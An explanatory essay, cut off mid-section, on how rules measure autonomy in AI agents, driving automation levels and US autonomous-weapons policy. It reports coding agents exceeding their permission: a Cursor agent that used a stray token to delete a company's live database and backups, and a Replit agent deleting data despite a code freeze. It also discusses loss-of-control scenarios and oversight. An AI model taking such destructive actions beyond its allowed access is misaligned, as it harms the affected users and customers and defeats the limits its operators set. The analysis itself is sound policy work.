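# Should AI risk frameworks measure autonomy as discretion, scope or unsupervised time?

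## What can autonomy mean in a rule about AI risk?

In rules about machines, autonomy is roughly the degree to which a system works without a person directing it. Many rules sort systems this way. The car industry grades driving systems by level of automation, the Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, and AI companies promise stronger safeguards once their models can do certain work alone. The reasoning is that a machine needs more care as people take a smaller part in running it. But the word covers several quantities that can vary separately: how much a system decides for itself, how much its actions can affect, and how long it runs before a person could step in. Two episodes from early 2026 show how far these can diverge. Both involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working as an agent, meaning that it used tools to take a series of actions toward a goal.

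Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The agents worked for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, and mostly picked their own next tasks. They had no internet access, and each ran inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the host machine. One agent accidentally issued a command that killed its own process, which ended its loop but harmed nothing else.

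On April 24, 2026, the other agent took nine seconds to delete the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026). The agent, a coding tool called Cursor, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the software when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. This also erased the backups. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs,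 2026) had incorrectly described months of records as permanently lost.

| | Compiler agents | PocketOS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Wide: own tasks and methods, toward a goal Carlini set | Narrow as assigned, though the agent took a step nobody had requested |
| Reach | Sealed containers, no internet | A live database and its backups |
| Time without a person | Long stretches of a two-week project | Nine seconds for the deletion |
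| Harm | One agent ended its own loop | Customer records gone until the host restored them |

By running time the compiler project is far more autonomous, and by the freedom its agents had from the start it is too. By reach, the order flips. (Carlini did rewrite the tests when the agents got stuck, so no single stretch without a person lasted the full two weeks.)

### Discretion, scope and unsupervised time

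Discretion is the range of choices about ends and means that people leave to a system. Suppose two agents each have an hour unsupervised with a firm's email account and the same list of 40 late-paying customers. One has instructions to send everyone on the list a fixed reminder. The other has instructions to get the customers to pay, so it must decide whom to write to, what to offer and how hard to press. The second agent has more discretion, although both have the same scope and unsupervised time.

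Scope is the set of tasks, places, tools, resources and people that a system's actions can reach. When Crane asked for an explanation of the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, but it does point to scope as the variable that mattered. If the token had given access only to the test environment, the same choice in the same nine seconds would have deleted only test data.

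Unsupervised time is how long a system runs before a person could notice a problem and effectively intervene. Suppose an agent is allowed only to restart a web server when it stops responding. A faulty cycle of restarts would last about ten minutes if an engineer reads the agent's log every ten minutes, but up to a week if the engineer reads it only on Mondays. Running time is an imperfect measure of unsupervised time, since a person may be watching throughout. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it stops, and describes that duration as an imperfect proxy for autonomy. For instance, a faster model does the same work in less time without anyone supervising it more closely.

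Existing definitions of autonomy often pick one of these quantities or combine two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) notes that robotics researchers generally mean the ability to run for a long time without a human operator, which is close to unsupervised time. The paper itself defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to work without user involvement, and it puts the agent's tools under a separate term, agency. On these definitions, an agent that runs constantly in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the reverse. Anthropic uses "autonomy" more loosely, for independence from human direction and oversight, which combines discretion and unsupervised time in one score, since an agent can score high both because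 it makes its own decisions and because nobody is involved.

Philosophers usually use "autonomy" differently, to mean self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the word this way when it discusses how AI affects the people who rely on it. A rule about a coding agent or a missile doesn't have to settle whether the machine has values.

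### Models, scaffolds and recommenders

A rule also has to name the thing it rates. An AI model turns inputs into outputs, such as text, and cannot delete anything on its own. It becomes an agent when it runs inside an agent scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop. Without altering the model, Carlini's experiment raised both discretion and unsupervised time well above what the standard Claude Code product allows. Claude Code normally works for a while, then stops and waits for a person to answer a question or give the next instruction. Carlini wrapped it in a few lines of code that skipped its permission prompts and started a new session whenever the last one ended. The agents kept notes on failed approaches in shared files, which served as memory between sessions, and claimed tasks by writing small "lock" files so that two of them would not do the same job.

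If the scaffold matters this much, an assessor might learn a lot by reading it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose scoring an agent from its scaffold code, without running the agent. In an earlier workshop version, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score two attributes, impact and oversight, which are close to scope and unsupervised time.

A recommender, such as a search engine or video feed, ranks or suggests options and leaves any action to people. It may decide millions of rankings a day that no person reviews, so it can have plenty of discretion and run unsupervised for months. Its scope is harder to state because it affects the world only through the people who read its suggestions.

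### What a system can do, may do and does

The same measure gives different results depending on whether a rule refers to capability, permission or practice. Capability is what a system could do without a person if allowed. Permission, or granted autonomy, is what its operators allow it to do without a person. Practice is what it actually does without a person when in use.

Feng and colleagues base their argument on the difference between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. They argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make without changing the model, tools or environment. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

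An agent's written instructions can permit less than its access allows. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, which gave the PocketOS agent narrow permission. But the token it found carried broad permissions, and Railway's system accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. An inspector who read only the instructions would have put the agent in the wrong class. In a similar failure in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted data from a user's live database despite a "code freeze", an order to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported the fixes that Replit's chief executive announced: automatic separation of test and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation narrowed the agent's scope and the planning mode narrowed its permission, but none of the announced changes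 shortened the time it could run.

Practice can lag well behind capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this estimate with its usage records for Claude Code, in which the median stretch of work lasted around 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The two figures measure different things, since METR's counts the time a person would need for a task and Anthropic's counts elapsed time. Anthropic still concludes, on this and other evidence, that users grant its models less latitude than the models could handle. A rule about capability would therefore apply to many systems that users allow little latitude, while a rule about practice could take effect only after the use it covers had begun.

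### People in the loop and on it

Rules often try to limit autonomy by requiring a person in the process. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system carries it out. A human on the loop watches the system work and can override it. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver is needed only for consequential actions and for problems the agent cannot solve alone. The observer, roughly the weakest form of human on the loop, can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

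Feng and colleagues worry that users asked to approve requests will eventually do so without reading them. Monitoring fails when harm happens too quickly for a person to intervene, and no one reading a log could have stopped a nine-second deletion. After the incident, Crane demanded a human in the loop at that one point, with destructive operations requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as an SMS or a typed name.

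As they gain experience, users of Claude Code tend to move from approving individual actions to supervising the agent. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that harder tasks could produce the same pattern. Either way, "human oversight" can describe two quite different amounts of unsupervised time.

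### Loss of control and what a threshold does

Autonomy is a concern in AI safety because of the danger of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe this as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A rule could define it as a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. The PocketOS incident fell well short of this, since the agent did not resist anyone and Railway undid the damage the same weekend. Some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

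Bengio and colleagues say loss of control requires three things: a system with sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity (a tendency to use those capabilities against what people intend), and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. They break the environment down into criticality (how important the systems it touches are), access (the channels and resources it can use) and permissions (what it has authority to do). Access and permissions make up most of scope, and criticality describes the importance of what falls within it. They treat time mainly as a capability, because they expect loss of control to require systems that can carry out complex plans over extended periods. They also distinguish a passive form, in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions. This form doesn't require a system to evade anyone, and a recommender could contribute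 to it as easily as an agent.

A risk framework turns such concerns into commitments by setting thresholds in advance and specifying what the developer will do when a system reaches one, such as tighten security, add monitoring or hold back a release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The choice of what a threshold measures is crucial because a system that doesn't reach the threshold doesn't trigger its safeguards.

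A wrong measure produces errors in both directions. A threshold of one hour of running time would have required extra protection for Carlini's sealed containers but none for the PocketOS agent's deletion. Anthropic's usage data show milder mismatches of the same kind. The company had Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated checks on whether computer systems were healthy averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving sodium and reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are a model's judgements, and some of the actions may have been simulations, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The ordering is still hard to dismiss, and assigning safeguards by autonomy score would put the health checks ahead of the chemical handling.

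Needless safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic, which sells these agents, argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Feng and colleagues raise a subtler problem with thresholds based on whether an agent can finish a task alone. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another fails the same test because it stops for a single approval. A framework could class the first as more dangerous, although the second poses much the same risk once a user gives that approval.

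## What do the driving automation levels measure?

The best-known scale for grading machines this way rates driving systems from 0 to 5. It comes from J3016, a standard that SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, first issued in 2014. SAE International wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2023), a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body.

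A driving automation level describes how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. This is narrower than how autonomous the car is, which people often take the level to measure. Discretion, scope and unsupervised time each appear in the definitions of the levels, but the level number doesn't measure any of them.

### The parts of driving

J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as deciding when to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering and braking. The tactical and operational parts make up the *dynamic driving task*, and the levels concern only that task. A robotaxi company could let software choose its cars' schedules, routes and destinations without changing their level. The levels therefore cover some of a system's discretion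 over means, but not its discretion over ends.

Engineers automated steering and speed control first. Noticing objects and events on the road and responding to them is harder to automate. A system can hold a car in its lane at a steady distance from the truck ahead and still fail to react when something falls off the truck, and a person who has to catch what the system misses is still driving.

The *fallback* is what happens when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. Someone or something must then keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, ideally off the road.

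Those conditions are the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day the manufacturer designed the system for. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless truck carries parts from a fenced-off seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only on specified roads and only in daylight.

### Levels 0 to 5

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something fails | Operational design domain |
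|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person does one, system the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A car with automatic emergency braking can be level 0, because the brakes intervene only for a moment and the driver does all the driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead while the driver steers, is level 1. At level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over, even without warning. General Motors' Super Cruise is level 2 even though drivers can take their hands off the wheel. A camera checks that they are still paying attention.

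At level 3 the person may stop watching. A typical level 3 feature drives in motorway traffic jams and issues a request to intervene when it reaches a situation it cannot handle, for example a crash scene. The person must then take over promptly. At level 4 nobody has to respond, because the system can reach a safe stop without help. A person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may be asleep. Level 5 works the same way but has no design limits on roads or weather, although a white-out snowstorm that no human could drive through could still stop the car.

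Each step up to level 4 moves a piece of work from the person to the machine. The step from 4 to 5 only widens the operational design domain. SAE International acknowledges that the division of work and the operating conditions are conceptually independent, and that it combined them in one set of levels "for simplicity". An accurate description of a feature from level 1 to level 4 must therefore state its scope, the operational design domain, separately from its level.

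### A shuttle and a car that goes almost anywhere

Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed tracks for decades, are level 4. One might circle a fenced two-kilometre loop at 25 km/h with nobody aboard in charge, whereas a level 2 system might steer and control speed on almost any paved road in the country, at up to 120 km/h.

The shuttle is two levels higher than the level 2 system, but its scope is far smaller, since it never meets a cyclist, a school crossing or an oncoming lorry. It also has few choices beyond when to slow down and stop, while the level 2 system has to handle merging traffic and roadworks. The shuttle has much more unsupervised time, because it may run for hours before anyone checks on it. The level 2 system should have none, since its driver is supposed to watch the road constantly. But drivers' attention lapses, and at 120 km/h a car travels about 167 metres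 of public road during a five-second lapse. A rule that assigned safeguards by level alone would put most of them on the shuttle.

SAE International similarly compares a level 4 shuttle in an enclosed area with a level 3 system on open roads in bad weather, and concludes that the level 3 system is much harder to build.

Time plays little part in the definitions. To count as driving automation, a system must perform its part of the task on a "sustained" basis, which means that it keeps working between events on the road and responds to them, not that it runs for a particular length of time. Ordinary cruise control doesn't qualify, even if it holds a car at the same speed for three hours, because it doesn't react to other traffic. The nearest thing to a time limit is at level 3, where the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. This gives the person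 some warning but doesn't limit how long the system may drive before the request. A feature that parks a car in two minutes and a taxi that drives all day can both be level 4.

The levels do track how quickly a person can take back the driving, which matters for loss of control. Systems at levels 1 to 3 must disengage immediately when the user requests it. Systems at levels 4 and 5 may delay, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend or a closely spaced convoy, where a sudden handover could cause a crash. Some level 4 cars have no steering wheel, and their passengers can at most demand a stop.

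### No "autonomous" cars and no level 2.5

J3016 avoids the word "autonomous". In robotics the word originally meant that a system had the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People later used it for anything automated, which obscured whether a car relied on outside help, such as data from other vehicles or the road. The standard calls a car that does "cooperative". People also use "autonomous" too inconsistently for it to be useful, since some reserve it for level 5 while some US state laws apply it from about level 3. Lawyers and philosophers use autonomy to mean self-government, and even the most advanced driving system isn't autonomous in that sense because it follows its users' commands.

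The ban on in-between levels has a more practical reason. Car companies and suppliers had begun to advertise "Level 2-Plus" systems. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, replied, "There are no in-betweens!" The person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or doesn't. A manufacturer cannot claim that its system does all the driving and also tell the owner to keep watching in case it makes a mistake. The same reasoning applies between levels 3 and 4. A car that can pull over by itself whenever the road has a shoulder, but needs its driver on a bridge without one, is level 3, because the driver has to stay available.

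The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to the roles it designed the feature and its user to perform. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A level 3 system remains level 3 even if its user falls asleep, and a prototype designed for level 4 remains level 4 while a test driver supervises every mile. In the terms used for AI agents, the level describes the autonomy a system is meant to have when it is finished and used properly, which can differ from what it can do today and from what its operators currently allow.

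### Criticism of the levels

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the levels describe engineering when the public needs to know what a driver has to do. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposes sorting cars by the responsibilities of the person using them. The four categories, listed in autoevolution's *AV safety expert proposes a new classification for autonomy levels*, are driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. In supervised automation the car does the ordinary driving while a person watches the road, and in autonomous operation no person has to watch.

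The testing category is the clearest example of what the change would achieve. Under J3016, a prototype with a test driver and a finished taxi with an empty front seat can both be level 4. Koopman puts them in different categories because the prototype depends on a trained person for its safety and the taxi doesn't. Koopman's scheme is therefore more informative about how much autonomy a system has been granted so far. The levels were still meant to be used in engineering, and PAVE's *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, a version of the same proposal, calls the scheme a complementary tool for public discussion.

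There is good evidence that the public misunderstands driving automation. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the criticisms of J3016 and cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no level 3 car was on sale in Europe. It also cites research showing that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" rather than "assist". Kim and colleagues expect the confusion between levels 2 and 3 to get worse, since newer level 2 systems allow hands-off driving and may start lane changes themselves. Such a car feels much like a level 3 car to the driver, who must still keep watching.

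Some drivers have ignored their role entirely. Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, used to check for attention by sensing hands on the steering wheel. Wendling described how some owners hung a weight on the wheel and left the driver's seat. Autopilot was still correctly classified as level 2, but the level doesn't measure how long those cars ran unsupervised.

Kim and colleagues also report that people keep treating the levels as a ranking in which higher is better. Wendling replies to critics that J3016 is a convention that "could be other than it is", and an engineering standard not aimed at the general public. J3016 itself describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are labels and imply no order of merit. Level 4 is not "better" than level 2, and calling a system level 3 does not imply that it is unsafe.

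This defence works for the definitions, which are consistent and which engineers can apply, but it is weaker on how people use them. The standard lists media and public discourse among the fields it should serve, and it describes the levels as a "step-wise progression". Readers who see numbers running from "no" to "full" automation will naturally take them as a ranking. Still, nobody has found an obviously better scheme. Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts from research, government and industry, and conclude that designing one is far from straightforward. In earlier consumer research they cite, no alternative wording emerged as the best for levels 2, 3 and 4.

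### Measuring safety instead

A car's automation level doesn't measure its safety, so safety needs a separate measure. For years the most quoted one was miles per disengagement. California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report each disengagement, which is when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and investors then ranked the companies by the average distance between disengagements.

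The figure is easy to distort. Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely. The cautious company will have the worse figure, although its tests are probably safer. A company can also improve its figure by moving its tests to quiet, wide roads. Cars without a test driver have no takeovers to count.

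Driverless cars still get help from people. Wendling gave the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in a control centre steers the car around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is level 4. The level doesn't depend on how often the car requests help, so a fleet that needs advice every mile and one that needs it once a month can both be level 4. Counting requests would distinguish the two fleets, but it would also reward a company whose cars proceed without help when they should request it.

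Crashes per driverless mile are harder to manipulate, and there are now enough miles to make the figure useful. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had reached 271 million miles without a human driver by its September 2026 update, as reported by Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo compares its record with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets:

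| Type of crash | Reduction against human benchmark | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 |

These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 predicted by the benchmark. The result for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes, roughly three compared with a predicted 58. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

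Waymo calculated these numbers itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the crash reports that companies must submit to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration against police-reported crashes involving human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles. Lewinsky noted in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception to the overall result.

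The agency's reports were the weak point because they cover crashes without the matching mileage that researchers need to calculate crash rates. Companies and police forces also differ in what they report. The institute concluded that the federal monitoring system is inadequate for tracking a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

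A crash rate also applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record is evidence about one operational design domain, not level 4 driving in general. That record also depends on the cars' remote assistants. If Waymo halved its remote staff, the cars would still be level 4, but the old crash rate might no longer apply.

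### What the UN regulation requires

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to member countries on July 30. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

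The regulation covers "automated driving systems", which is also J3016's term for levels 3 to 5. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting their performance, and each car must record safety data.

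Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this approach, a car comes under the regulation if it hands the whole driving task to a machine, but approval depends on evidence of how that machine performs in its own operating conditions.

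## What do military rules on autonomous weapons measure?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which updated a 2012 directive of the same name. It sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. This measures discretion, but only over target selection. The directive treats scope and time separately, as conditions on a weapon's design and as reasons for extra review.

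### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". With a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the individual targets or "specific target groups", and the weapon is supposed to attack only those.

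| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Common label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Sometimes nothing, once the weapon is in flight | In the loop | A homing missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon | Watch and stop an attack | On the loop | A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles |
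| Autonomous without supervision | Weapon | Nothing further | Out of the loop | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars |

The "loop" labels come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which notes that the classes depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still make many decisions itself. It may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a Pentagon official who wanted AI to optimise the flight of hypersonic missiles. Such software could make thousands of decisions per flight without changing how the missile is classified.

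The Harpy, a drone with much simpler software, counts as autonomous because nobody selects the particular radar it hits. People decide its purpose and list the acceptable targets beforehand. The drone then circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives on a match.

Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify because they find their own targets. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the missile's sensor will find only what the operator selected. A missile that homes in on the first ship it detects has only one possible target if it is fired at a warship 50 kilometres from any other vessel, but in a crowded strait it would in effect select the target. Crews who use these tactics limit the missile's discretion by limiting its scope.

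### What a weapon can do and what it may do

The definitions also mix capability with permission. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets itself, but is permitted to engage only those an operator has selected, could seem to fit both definitions.

Noah Tan describes such a weapon in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort. Tan concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one.

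The directive mostly classes weapons by how they are permitted to operate. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval without that approval. As with driving levels, the class depends on intended use, though observers may disagree about what a weapon did. Some analysts classed the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as fully autonomous after a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya, but its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator performs its strike missions.

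### A tank formation that scatters

An operator can select a group of targets at once if the group is discrete. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Tan tests this distinction with an example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive, and Tan asks whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

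Tan finds the directive unclear on this point and says such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the drones then violated the laws of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

Much depends on whether anyone tracked the tanks. If a reconnaissance aircraft followed each one from the moment of approval, the operator's selection still applies to those vehicles, and the drones only have to reach them. If nobody tracked them, a tank moving at 20 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres after 20 minutes. A drone searching that area might have to pick its target only by whether something looks like an enemy tank. The target would then be "any enemy tank around here", which is a class of target and, under the directive, not a specific target group.

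On that reading, the swarm would have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight, although its software and orders stayed the same. It gained discretion because time had passed and the search area had grown.

### Limits on time, place and target

The directive guards against cases like this by requiring both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. A commander who had approved an attack "in that valley, within half an hour" would have ruled out a long search for scattered tanks.

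The rule keeps a weapon within its commander's plan but sets no numerical limit on how much time or territory the plan can cover. A weapon could operate over a whole region for nine hours or over one hill for ten minutes and comply either way, provided that the commander intended it.

Scope also affects how much scrutiny a weapon receives. Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar group must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are three kinds of autonomous weapon:

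- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and select only materiel targets;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example to disable an engine without striking it.

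A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles falls under the first exemption. The same gun would need senior review if the navy adapted it to fire at people approaching a harbour, even if its software selected targets in the same way and an operator watched it just as closely. The exemption doesn't depend on operators having plenty of time either, because it covers defences against massed missile attacks, which leave them very little.

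An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from those approved. Apart from the algorithms, these mostly concern where the weapon operates and against what, so the approval works rather like a driving system's operational design domain. A drone approved to hunt radar trucks in open desert might need a new review before it hunted them in a city, although its autonomy class would be the same.

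The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any waiver since the defense act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance and all systems that are not weapons.

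The exclusion of mines is the oddest if autonomy means unsupervised time, because an anti-vehicle mine may lie in place for years and then explode under whatever vehicle sets it off. It makes almost no decisions, but no operator selects its victim. Mines are still regulated under separate policies and treaties.

The cyber exclusion matters more for AI agents. The directive would not cover an agent that selected and broke into an enemy's computer networks, no matter how many networks it could reach or how long it ran. It also does not cover unarmed reconnaissance drones or, on the usual reading, software that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should cover targeting software once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

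### Human judgment and human control

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. In 2021 a US Army colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement, and CSIS replied, "He is simply wrong." A defence official made the same mistake in June 2026, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

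People can exercise this judgment earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a Harpy over an area known to contain only enemy radars may have exercised it before takeoff. In 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility lets the standard work for both a missile defence battery and a slow surveillance-and-strike drone, but it also makes it hard to say when someone has violated the standard.

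Campaigners for stricter rules have generally preferred the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters usually want a person to understand the target and its surroundings well enough to decide on each attack, and to be able to intervene in time. That would restrict unsupervised time more than the American wording does. But governments have never agreed on a definition, and Tan considers the phrase just as ambiguous as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

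The International Committee of the Red Cross focuses on what it calls a weapon's critical functions, selecting and attacking targets. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line, but the Red Cross reaches stricter conclusions and regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use near civilians, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. Discretion determines which weapons the proposal covers, but most of the restrictions concern scope and time.

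Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The forum decides by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up an agreement. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. In July 2026, Tan reported modest progress but no agreement on the core goals, partly because countries still disagreed about how to define the weapons.

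### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The definition of an operator-supervised weapon assumes that a person with a chance to intervene can use that chance. Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war test that assumption. On March 23, a US Army Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

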